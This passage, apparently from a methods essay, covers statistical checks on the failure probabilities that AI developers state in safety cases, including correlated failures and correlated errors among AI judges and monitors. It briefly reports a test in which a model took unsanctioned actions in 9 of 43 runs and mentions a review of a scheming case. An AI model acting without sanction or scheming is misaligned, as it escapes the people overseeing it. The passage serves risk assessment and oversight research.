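The number of cases, 120, matters less than the number of failures expected among them, which is 1.2 if the developers are right and 6 if the rate is 5%. To have about the same power to detect a fivefold error, a reviewer needs 1,200 cases for a claimed rate of 0.1% and 12,000 for a claimed rate of 0.01%. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) shows the same pattern in simulations of several tests of whether two quantities are related. When the number of rare events stayed fixed, adding ordinary observations did not increase the tests' power.

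### Testing the pivotal cases

In the previous section's example, the reviewer flagged 40 of the 400 systems to which the developer had given a 1% probability of failure, and the flagged systems' true failure rate was 7%. Following the reviewer's advice is worthwhile if more than 2% of flagged systems fail, so the check should test whether their failure rate exceeds 2%. Rejecting the 2% rate when three or more of the 40 systems fail gives a false alarm rate of 4.6%, but a power of only 54% against the true rate of 7%. The check would therefore fail to show that the advice helps almost half the time, even though following it would halve the regulator's costs.

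To raise the power to 80% and keep false alarms below 5%, the regulator needs 95 pivotal cases and a cutoff of five failures. If one case in ten is pivotal, it needs about 950 safety cases in total. Testing all 400 systems together wouldn't help, because the developer's 1% is correct on average. The regulator has to restrict the check to pivotal cases, which leaves it with a tenth of the data.

A standard test on the difference between the two parties' losses can be misleading when failures are rare. Each pivotal system that doesn't fail counts 2 units in the developer's favor, and each failure counts 98 units in the reviewer's. If none of the 40 systems fails, all the differences are the same, so a test that estimates uncertainty from the spread of the data would put it at zero and favor the developer. This would happen 45% of the time even if the true failure rate were exactly 2%, where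 neither party's advice is better.

In *Comparing tail forecasts*, Coelho (2026) proves a general version of this result for the Diebold–Mariano test, a common way to compare forecasters. When extreme outcomes are scarce, the test tends to favor the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which is better. Coelho also compared forecasts of extreme losses on seven stock indices in windows of 250 days, in which about six losses would be expected to exceed an accurate model's forecast. Of the significant results that favored the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favored the more cautious one. The binomial test avoids this bias because it calculates the expected variation from the 2% rate being tested, not from the handful of outcomes.

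### Cases with different stated probabilities

Real developers will state many different probabilities, so a single binomial calculation won't do. The Spiegelhalter test, from 1986, handles them without any grouping. With *p* and *y* again standing for the stated probability and the outcome, *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) gives the statistic as

Z = Σ(*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / √[Σ(1 − 2*p*)² *p*(1 − *p*)].

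If the stated probabilities are accurate and there are enough failures, Z roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a value above 2 or below −2 would be suspicious.

For the 1,000 systems in the first section's calibration table, Z is only 0.37, which gives almost no sign of the errors in the 2% and 10% rows. When every *p* is small, 1 − 2*p* is close to 1, and the test does little more than compare total failures with the total expected. Those errors nearly cancel in the totals.

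*Weighted Brier Score* also describes a version that gives more weight to errors near the cutoffs that matter for decisions. With all the weight on a cutoff just above 2%, Z rises to 1.94, because nearly all of the statistic comes from the systems that the regulator left unrestricted. Under the bell curve, the chance of a value that high is 2.6%, but an exact calculation gives nearly 5%. The approximation is rough even with 16 failures, so when failures are rarer, a reviewer should calculate the probabilities exactly or estimate them by simulation.

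### When nothing has failed

A clean record is the best possible news, and it still proves less than people tend to think. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting no deaths in their first series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

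By the same rule, supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, and one failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. The illustrative limit of one in ten million from the first section would take 30 million clean cases.

A regulator who chooses the wrong formula can require far more tests than necessary. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that doesn't exploit the low variance of rare events. With no failures in *n* tests, it gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about √(1.5/*n*). Showing that the rate is below 1% then takes 15,000 failure-free tests instead of 300, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 150 million instead of 30,000. The paper concedes that such bounds are "notoriously conservative" and might lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

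Software engineers have been arguing about these numbers for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical systems on airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. That sounds extravagant, but it still allows roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under their model, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

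*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds that the system will survive the next thousand. An observer would have to watch for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to get even odds that it will survive the next billion.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with evidence of a developer's good record on earlier products helps somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They show that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system falls short. This calculation also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and there was no accepted way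 to measure the resemblance.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that the limit on what anyone can verify depends on the system and the evidence. Readers of the earlier paper had often taken it to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt was now about whether the test set-up could be trusted. This applies well to AI, where a developer can easily run 30,000 attacks on a filter, but a regulator is unlikely ever to observe 30,000 comparable systems over a year of real use.

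Another objection is that the formulas assume constant conditions, while developers update their systems and users change. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts this but replies that constant conditions are the most favorable case. If the evidence can't support a claim when all of it is relevant, it can't do so when some of it is out of date. I think this is right, so the formulas are more useful for rejecting claims than for supporting them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that current quantitative and formal methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave.

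### Conservative Bayesian inference

If observation alone can't support the claim, the developer has to draw some confidence from other sources. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior distribution over possible failure rates, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape chosen for that distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, the developer specifies only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them.

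Suppose the developer of the coding assistant is 90% confident before testing that the filter lets through at most 0.1% of attacks. The regulator wants 95% confidence that it lets through at most 1%. The worst case consistent with the developer's belief has 90% of the probability at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%, where the filter is unacceptable but still passes most tests.

The odds in favor of the good filter start at 9 to 1. The good filter stops an attack with a probability of 0.999 and the bad one with a probability of 0.99, so each attack stopped multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and

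9 × (0.999/0.99)ⁿ ≥ 19 when *n* ≥ 83.

The developer needs 83 clean tests instead of the 300 under the 3/*n* rule. With only 10% prior confidence, it would need 569.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found the same pattern for self-driving cars. By the classical method, showing with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. It takes 69 million miles if testers start out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they start out 10% confident.

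Relying on fewer tests is justified only if the prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence mainly on the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that met the goal. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence. No AI developer has published such a record for a safety claim about a frontier model, and confirming each of the eight successes would take a long period of observation. A reviewer who doubts the prior confidence can rerun the calculation with a lower figure. If 83 tests are enough at 90%, for example, 232 are needed at 70%.

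The method also assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose a car has covered 69 million clean miles and the manufacturer updates its software. If the manufacturer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the manufacturer is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, far more than the original covered. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a reviewer should ask them to state in writing how confident they are that each new model is no worse than the last.

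Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call the method's caution "relative, not absolute", because the worst-case arrangement of belief depends on the question. After the 83 clean tests, the average chance that the next attack gets through is at most about 0.15%. The worst case for this question puts the doubtful 10% of belief at a failure rate of about 1.3%, instead of the 1% used for a confidence statement. A regulator who needs the overall probability of failure therefore can't reuse the confidence statement's worst case.

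Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs of a car's safety monitor that record each failure but not its type, so a false alarm that makes the car brake is recorded the same way as a missed collision. They found that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The log for an AI filter should likewise distinguish a harmless request that the filter blocked from an attack that it let through.

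### Counting precursors

Near misses are more common than failures, so a reviewer might count them instead. Suppose that one near miss in twenty turns into a break-in. If the developer's stated 1% probability of a break-in is correct, about 20% of systems should have a near miss. If the true risk is 2%, about 40% should. With 40 systems, rejecting the developer's claim at 13 or more near misses gives a false alarm rate of 4.3% and a power of 87%. The test that counted break-ins directly in 120 systems had a power of 22% against the same twofold error.

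All of this depends on the conversion rate of one in twenty, which someone has to estimate from actual failures. If the record contains 40 near misses and 2 break-ins, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%, so the small number of failures still limits how precise the estimate can be. The rate can also change. A developer that improves its monitoring may record more near misses even as the danger falls, and training away the visible warning signs may reduce the number recorded without making the system any safer.

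In driverless cars, a well-known precursor to accidents is a human driver taking over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these take-overs useful for planning but not a sound basis for safety decisions. For break-ins, a reviewer could test the conversion rate, the fraction of near misses that become break-ins, by checking whether companies with more near misses also had more break-ins, but there is no comparable data for a catastrophe. The UK exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs gives a decent estimate of a precursor rate, but nobody knows what fraction of such actions would lead to a disaster.

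### Predictions of test results

A developer could also predict the results of its own safety tests before running them. It might give a 10% chance that an outside red team will get past the filter within a day, and similar odds for many other tests. With 200 such predictions at 10%, a check that rejects the estimates when 28 or more tests fail would wrongly reject accurate estimates about 4% of the time, and would detect a true failure rate of 20% about 99% of the time. A company could collect that many predictions in a year, but might take a decade to deploy that many systems.

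This shows how well the developer understands its tests. It is evidence about break-ins only if the tests resemble real use and skill at judging 10% events carries over to 1% events. Touzet and colleagues point out that published risk estimates mostly measure what models can do, which is a source of risk and not the risk itself. A developer might predict capability scores accurately and still misjudge how many criminals will try to use the model.

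Conventional software offers some evidence on the first condition. Engineers can learn which reliability models to trust for a program by scoring them on its successive failures, and Littlewood and Strigini report that some predictions based on realistic tests proved accurate in later use. But the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and the method worked only for modest reliability targets. For one command-and-control system, the total test time needed was 22 times the estimated average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. An AI developer could test the link between testing and real use by making paired predictions, one for a red-team exercise and one for the first six months of real use, and comparing their accuracy.

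### Scoring experts

A panel of experts will usually still have to supply the numbers for which there is no data. Cooke's method, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke, first tests the experts on questions whose answers the organizer knows and they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it has a 50% chance of falling below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about 1 answer fall below the low value, 9 between the low and middle values, 9 between the middle and high values, and 1 above the high value.

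The organizer measures how far the actual counts differ from that pattern. If *s* is the observed share in each of the four regions and *q* is the expected share, the statistic is 2 × 20 × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*q*). The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly. An expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1. An expert with 5 answers in each region has a statistic of 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001, because half of the answers fell outside the expert's 90% ranges. The method also gives each expert a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies the two scores to set the expert's weight. It can drop experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

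The weights help only if experts who do well on the practice questions also do well on the real one. An organizer can test this by setting the weights on half of the questions and checking whether the weighted panel beats a simple average on the other half. This is a fair test for quantities like those in the questions, but it is much less informative about rare events. If an expert gives a 1% probability to each of 20 events and none of them happens, the record looks perfect, but there would be a 36% chance of the same record if the right figure were 5%. Detecting that error with 86% power would take 120 cases, as before.

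Work on AI risk has made little progress on this kind of check. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues recommended structured expert panels with calibration and explicit uncertainty, but said that methods for calibrated judgement at scale still had to be developed. The 2025 panel of GPT-4o-mini copies was tested in this way, but its practice forecasts had little in common with the doubts it later assessed about a cyber safety case. The 2026 review of Google DeepMind's scheming case produced no numerical estimates that anyone could score.

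Better practice questions for such a panel would be about AI safety itself, such as how many attacks the next red team will get past a filter or how many flaws an audit will find. Organizers could have the answers within weeks. An expert who did badly would deserve less weight on the harder questions, but doing well would not show that an expert can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

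## When the outcomes of different cases are linked

The calculations so far have treated 120 systems as 120 separate pieces of evidence. That would be reasonable if unrelated companies had each trained a model in their own way, hired their own red team and faced different attackers. Real AI safety cases have much more in common, so one mistake can leave dozens of systems exposed at once, and a run of failures may then amount to only one piece of evidence.

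### Common causes

Few companies build frontier models, so one developer may supply a large share of the cases in a calibration table, and its successive models are trained in similar ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers which safety techniques on a single system might fail together. The same question applies across systems, because two models that rely on the same technique for good behavior will tend to misbehave in the same circumstances.

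Developers may also share a public test, a monitoring tool or a red team. The same few outside reviewers read their safety cases, and a reviewer who overlooks a hazard in one will probably overlook it in the next. Attackers also link the outcomes, because once somebody publishes a trick that gets past one filter, others will try it on every similar filter within days.

Insurers worry about this more than most, because linked losses can ruin them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares AI agents with employees, who can also fall for a well-written phishing message. But a developer can change how all its agents think overnight, which no employer can do with a workforce. The report predicts that private insurers will offer only limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion, and almost none above that. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a fault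 in an upstream model simultaneously reaches every company that deployed it, without an outside trigger such as a storm. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that buying from several vendors doesn't remove this risk if they all build on the same model.

That paper also mentions that every user benefits when the provider fixes a defect. If the first break-in of the year leads all developers to close the same hole, that failure makes others less likely in systems released later. But systems already in use when somebody discovers the hole are more likely to fail together.

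### The effective number of cases

Suppose each of *n* systems fails with probability *p*. Each outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation *r*, each pair has a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, and there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. So

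variance of the failure count = *np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the observed failure rate. With *m* independent cases that variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. The two are equal when *m* is

effective number of cases = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 120 cases and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of independent cases is 120/6.95, or about 17. Even a correlation this small matters a lot when failures are rare. Learning that one system has failed raises the probability that any other system fails from *p* to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), here from 1% to about 6%.

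| Correlation *r* | 120 cases | 1,200 cases | 12,000 cases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 81 | 207 | 245 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 55 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Correlated cases can provide no more evidence than 1/*r* independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. At a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20 independent cases, and 20 independent systems with a 1% failure rate would have no failures 82% of the time.

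Pivotal cases are probably linked more closely than the rest, because a reviewer often flags systems for a shared reason. If the reviewer distrusts one red team and flags all 95 systems that relied on it, the 95 outcomes are mostly evidence about one thing, whether that red team was any good.

### One flawed test

Suppose 120 developers all rely on the same red-team exercise. There is a 10% chance that the exercise is flawed, in which case every system has a 5.5% chance of failing. If the exercise is sound, every system has a 0.5% chance. Given the state of the exercise, the systems fail independently. Each developer works out

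0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%

and states 1%, which is exactly right. The reviewer then applies the earlier rule and rejects the 1% if four or more of the 120 systems fail.

| Failures among 120 systems | Independent, 1% each | Exercise sound | Exercise flawed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9% | 54.8% | 0.1% | 49.3% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.0% | 0.8% | 29.8% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 9.9% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
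| 3 | 8.7% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 4 or more | 3.3% | 0.3% | 90.1% | 9.3% |

The false alarm rate is 9.3%, almost three times what the reviewer intended. The opposite mistake is more common. Nine times in ten, the exercise is sound and the systems fail at half the stated rate, so the developers look too cautious. If the reviewer then persuades them to lower their estimates to 0.5%, those estimates no longer allow for the chance that the exercise is flawed.

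Adding more cases from the same period slightly raises the false alarm rate. With 1,200 systems, a reviewer who assumes independence would reject the 1% estimate at 19 or more failures. A flawed exercise would produce about 66 failures and a sound one about 6, so the false alarm rate is now 10%, the chance that the exercise is flawed. The developers' 1% depends on how often such exercises are flawed. The extra cases give no information about that, although they show very clearly whether this exercise was flawed.

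The reviewer could raise the cutoff. With 120 systems, a cutoff of seven failures brings the false alarm rate to just under 5%, but the chance of detecting a true rate of 5% in every system, with no link between systems, falls from 86% to 39%. With 12,000 systems, the cutoff would have to be around 660 failures. A true rate of 5% would produce about 600, so the check would miss it more than 99% of the time. A reviewer who knew the rates of 0.5% and 5.5% exactly could notice that 600 failures fits neither, but nobody will know them that precisely.

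The correlation in this example is only about 0.023, which makes the 120 cases worth about 32 independent ones. But the correlation doesn't determine the false alarm rate. Suppose instead that all the systems share a failure rate that has a 1% chance of being about 16% and is otherwise 0.85%. Each system still has a 1% chance of failing and the correlation is still 0.023, but the four-failure rule now gives a false alarm only 2.9% of the time, slightly less than under independence. The chance of fifteen or more failures, however, rises from about 0.03% in the first example to 0.9%. The effective number of cases describes only the spread of the failure rate, so a reviewer can't rely on a binomial test with 32 cases.

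### The one-factor model

Banks have long faced the same difficulty with loans, because a recession pushes many borrowers into default together. The usual description is the one-factor model behind the international bank capital rules known as Basel II. Each borrower has a hidden score that combines a factor *X*, common to all borrowers, with a factor ξ of the borrower's own. Both follow a standard bell curve. The borrower defaults if

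√ρ × *X* + √(1 − ρ) × ξ ≤ *t*,

where *t* is set so that the overall probability of default is *p*. The number ρ, called the asset correlation, measures how much of the score is common. Once *X* is known, defaults are independent, and the default rate for the year is

Φ[(*t* − √ρ × *X*) / √(1 − ρ)],

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. If *p* is 1%, the rates look like this.

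| Kind of year | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| One-in-twenty bad year | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| One-in-a-thousand bad year | 4.7% | 14.6% |

For AI systems, *X* might be the quality of that year's shared tests or the skill of that year's attackers. The model uses a continuous range from good years to bad ones, instead of the exercise that is either flawed or sound.

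The asset correlation ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, while *r* is the correlation between the failures themselves. At a 1% failure rate, a ρ of 0.05 corresponds to an *r* of only about 0.004, and a ρ of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.024, close to the value in the shared-exercise example. A reviewer who mistakes a ρ of 0.05 for an *r* of 0.05 will think that 120 cases are equivalent to 17 independent ones, when they are equivalent to about 81.

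*A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (Tasche, 2003) used the model to correct the binomial test of a forecast probability of default (PD). A forecast gets a green light if the number of defaults is within the range expected 95% of the time if the forecast is accurate, yellow if it is above that range but within the 99.9% range, and red if it is higher still. Yellow means the forecast looks too low, but bad luck could still explain the defaults. The table gives Tasche's limits for a forecast of 1%.

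| Loans | Green up to: independent | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | Yellow up to: independent | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 250 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 15 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 24 | 39 | 21 | 50 | 148 |

The corrected limits are approximations. A second method in the paper gives limits of 42 and 118, instead of 39 and 148, for 1,000 loans at the higher correlation. The correction matters much more for large portfolios than for small ones, because a larger portfolio averages out chance differences between individual borrowers but not the effect of the common factor.

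Tasche's *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (2006) gives a later example of how much the judgment of a forecast can depend on ρ. A bank forecasts a 1% default rate for 1,000 borrowers, and 19 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of 19 or more is 0.7%, and the forecast looks clearly wrong. If ρ is 0.05, the chance is 11.1%, and a supervisor would have to accept the forecast.

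These corrections protect an accurate forecaster, but they can also pass forecasts that led the regulator to large losses. With a ρ of 0.2, 39 failures among 1,000 AI systems with a stated probability of 1% would still get a green light. Under the 2% threshold, the regulator would have borne 3,900 units of harm, compared with a loss of 2,000 from restricting all the systems. The green light means only that one bad year can't prove the forecast wrong, not that the decisions turned out well.

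Dependence also weakens the evidence from a nearly clean record. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) considers a bank that has seen one default among 1,000 borrowers in one year. With 90% confidence, the upper limit on the default rate is 0.39% if defaults are independent, 1.9% if ρ is 0.18, and 2.9% if ρ is 0.24. If AI systems had the same record, the regulator could rule out a failure rate above its 2% threshold if ρ were 0.18, but not if it were 0.24.

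### How similar are the errors of different models?

To apply any of this to AI, a reviewer needs an estimate of the correlation. One source of evidence is how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made the same mistakes more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so the correlation may grow as models improve.

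*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

These results matter if reviewers use AI models to check safety cases or watch for misbehavior. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.39. Applied to judges, the formula for the effective number of cases gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could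 never raise this number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Differences in difficulty between items explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy compared with independent judges.

Switching to a different company's model helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, reading the verdicts both from the models' text and from their internal activity. If two models wrongly accept a false claim at rates *a* and *b*, the rate at which both accept it is

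*ab* + *r* × √[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)].

In one of the internal readings, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another internal reading it rose slightly. The first term in the formula doesn't depend on the correlation, so the lower accuracy of a monitor from another company can easily cancel the benefit of its independence.

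Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They gave each model two claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "x > y" and "x < y" for two different numbers. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses shared errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are the errors a reviewer would most want to find.

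The one-factor model may underestimate how often AI models all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A one-factor model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%, and a more flexible version with a separate correlation for each pair predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems the true rate is uncertain, but both predictions fall below its 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also proves that for three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them fail together, as in the two versions of the shared-exercise example. Confusing the two kinds of correlation makes the error far worse. The prediction fell to 0.16% when Chen used the correlation between models' right-or-wrong results instead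 of the correlation between their hidden scores.

AI models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 30% chance will both be 70 percentage points too low if it happens, even if they reached that figure independently. But this is also true of people, so the gap is still a reason for caution about expert panels made up of AI models, including the 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini that assessed a cyber safety case.

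### From shared errors to shared failures

These figures don't measure the correlation that a calibration check needs, because they describe models answering identical questions, while deployed systems face different customers and attackers. They also come from tasks on which models often err, and the same hidden correlation (ρ) produces a much smaller *r* when failures are rare. Kohli's 0.39, at error rates of about a third, corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. At a 1% failure rate, that ρ would give an *r* of about 0.17 and limit the effective number of cases to about six. That limit is probably too pessimistic for break-ins at different companies, but it might be about right for systems that all face the same new attack in the same week.

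An alternative is to estimate the correlation from past failures, as banks do, but AI regulators have no comparable history. Tasche's 2011 paper fits the model to firms that the rating agency Moody's considered relatively safe. From 1990 to 2010 there were 54 defaults in 53,630 firm-years. Eleven of the 21 years had no defaults, while 39 of the 54 occurred in 2002, 2008 and 2009. The fitted ρ was 0.24. The method is unreliable when the record is very short. When Tasche tried an invented record with a single default in eight years, the fitted correlation was zero. This isn't evidence that defaults are independent, because a single default can't show whether they cluster.

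*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about insurance for AI services. There have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate dependence directly, so any estimate has to come from analogies with cloud outages, attacks on shared software or faulty model updates. These analogies are reasonable for failures that begin with a supplier, but much less helpful for a hidden flaw in training that many models share.

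A regulator could also estimate the correlation from how much the number of near misses varies from year to year. If 20% of systems have a near miss each year, 40 independent systems would have about 8, usually give or take 2 or 3. With a correlation of 0.05, the typical variation would be more than 4. The regulator would need many years of counts, and would have to assume that whatever links near misses also links break-ins to the same degree.

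In the meantime somebody has to choose a value for ρ. Tasche (2003) suggests leaving the choice to national supervisors and considers 0.05 appropriate for Germany. The 2011 paper uses 0.18 and 0.24 because they lie within the Basel II range for companies, but says there is "no convincing rationale" for preferring them to other values. An AI regulator would have even less basis for its choice. Developers would prefer a high correlation if many systems had failed, because it makes the failures easier to reconcile with their estimates, and a low one if few had failed, because it makes the good record stronger evidence of safety. The regulator should therefore fix one value before the outcomes are known and use it in both cases.

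### Checks that depend less on the correlation

A regulator can reduce the problem by grouping cases according to what they share. Suppose the 120 systems rely on 12 separate red-team exercises, ten systems to each, and each exercise independently has a 10% chance of being flawed. The correlation between cases in the same group is still 0.023, but cases in different groups are uncorrelated. The 120 cases are then equivalent to about 100 independent ones instead of 32, and the four-failure rule gives a false alarm 4.8% of the time instead of 9.3%. To form the groups, the regulator has to know which model, tests, monitoring tools and reviewers each safety case relied on, so developers should have to list them. Even then, two exercises that look separate may use the same library of attacks.

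A regulator could instead assume the worst possible dependence. If 120 systems each have a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 1.2, however the failures are linked. The chance of *c* or more failures cannot exceed 1.2/*c*, because otherwise those outcomes alone would push the average above 1.2. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the regulator has to set the cutoff at 24 failures. Even a cutoff of 23 would be too low, since there might be a 5.2% chance that exactly 23 systems fail together and a 94.8% chance that none do. For any number of cases, the observed failure rate must reach 20 times the stated one. This check would catch a developer who said 1% when the true rate was 30%, but it would almost never catch a true rate of 5%.

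The same trade-off arises when a reviewer tests many groups of stated probabilities at once. In *Validation of Credit Default Probabilities via Multiple Testing Procedures*, Döhler (2010) calculates that 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Standard corrections can guard against any dependence between the tests, but Döhler warns that they may be too conservative. Döhler prefers to simulate the outcomes with a one-factor model, which again requires a value for ρ.

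Worst-case reasoning becomes more useful when the assessor can justify some beliefs about the system and the links between its tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to tests in which one failure may make the next more likely. The assessor states how much they doubt that the tests are independent, along with their other beliefs. Assuming independence sometimes does little harm, but in other cases a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. This is because an unreliable system can easily produce a long streak of successes if its outcomes come in long runs, whereas a few isolated failures would show that the outcomes don't all come in one block. An assessor who begins with too little confidence can even lose some of it as the successful tests accumulate. A companion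 paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), gives similar bounds on the failure probability. Both papers deal with repeated runs of one piece of software, so a regulator would have to adapt them to a set of different AI systems.

The reviewer can also collect data from more periods instead of more cases. Tasche's 2006 paper describes a test that uses only the failure rate for each year. It compares the average of those rates with the forecast, and estimates the uncertainty from how much the rates differ between years. Outcomes in the same year can be linked in any way, as long as the years are independent of one another. Tasche simulated five years of data with a forecast of 2%, using a version of the test designed for a 10% false alarm rate. It rejected the forecast 99% of the time when the true rate was 5%, but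 only 30% of the time when the true rate was 2.5%.

The test does worse when bad years are rare and severe. Suppose thousands of systems each year rely on one exercise, and developers replace it every year with a new one that has its own 10% chance of being flawed. With five years of data and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the test rejects the accurate 1% less than 1% of the time. If the chance of a flaw is really 30%, the true failure rate is 2%, twice what the developers stated, and the test notices only 16% of the time. It takes 29 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one flawed exercise when the chance each year is 10%. The years may not be independent either. In the Moody's data, the fitted correlation between the common factors of neighboring years was 0.58, and AI developers who keep using the same exercise would link their years even more closely. (Tests that follow the order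 in which outcomes arrive can relax this assumption.)

When the reviewer knows what the cases share, it may be easier to examine that directly. In the example with 120 systems, the expected loss is 120 units of harm if the regulator leaves them all unrestricted and 240 units if it restricts them all, so it leaves them alone. If it learned beforehand that the exercise was flawed, it would restrict the systems and lose 240 units instead of 660. That saves 420 units one time in ten, so a reliable inspection of the exercise is worth up to 42 units. The regulator would also have the result before any system failed.

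## Checks that replace independence with forecasts made in sequence

If developers state each probability after seeing the earlier outcomes, a reviewer doesn't need to know how the outcomes are correlated. Each probability only has to be correct given everything known at the time, so the developer has to account for any correlation in the next estimate.

### A running total with no drift

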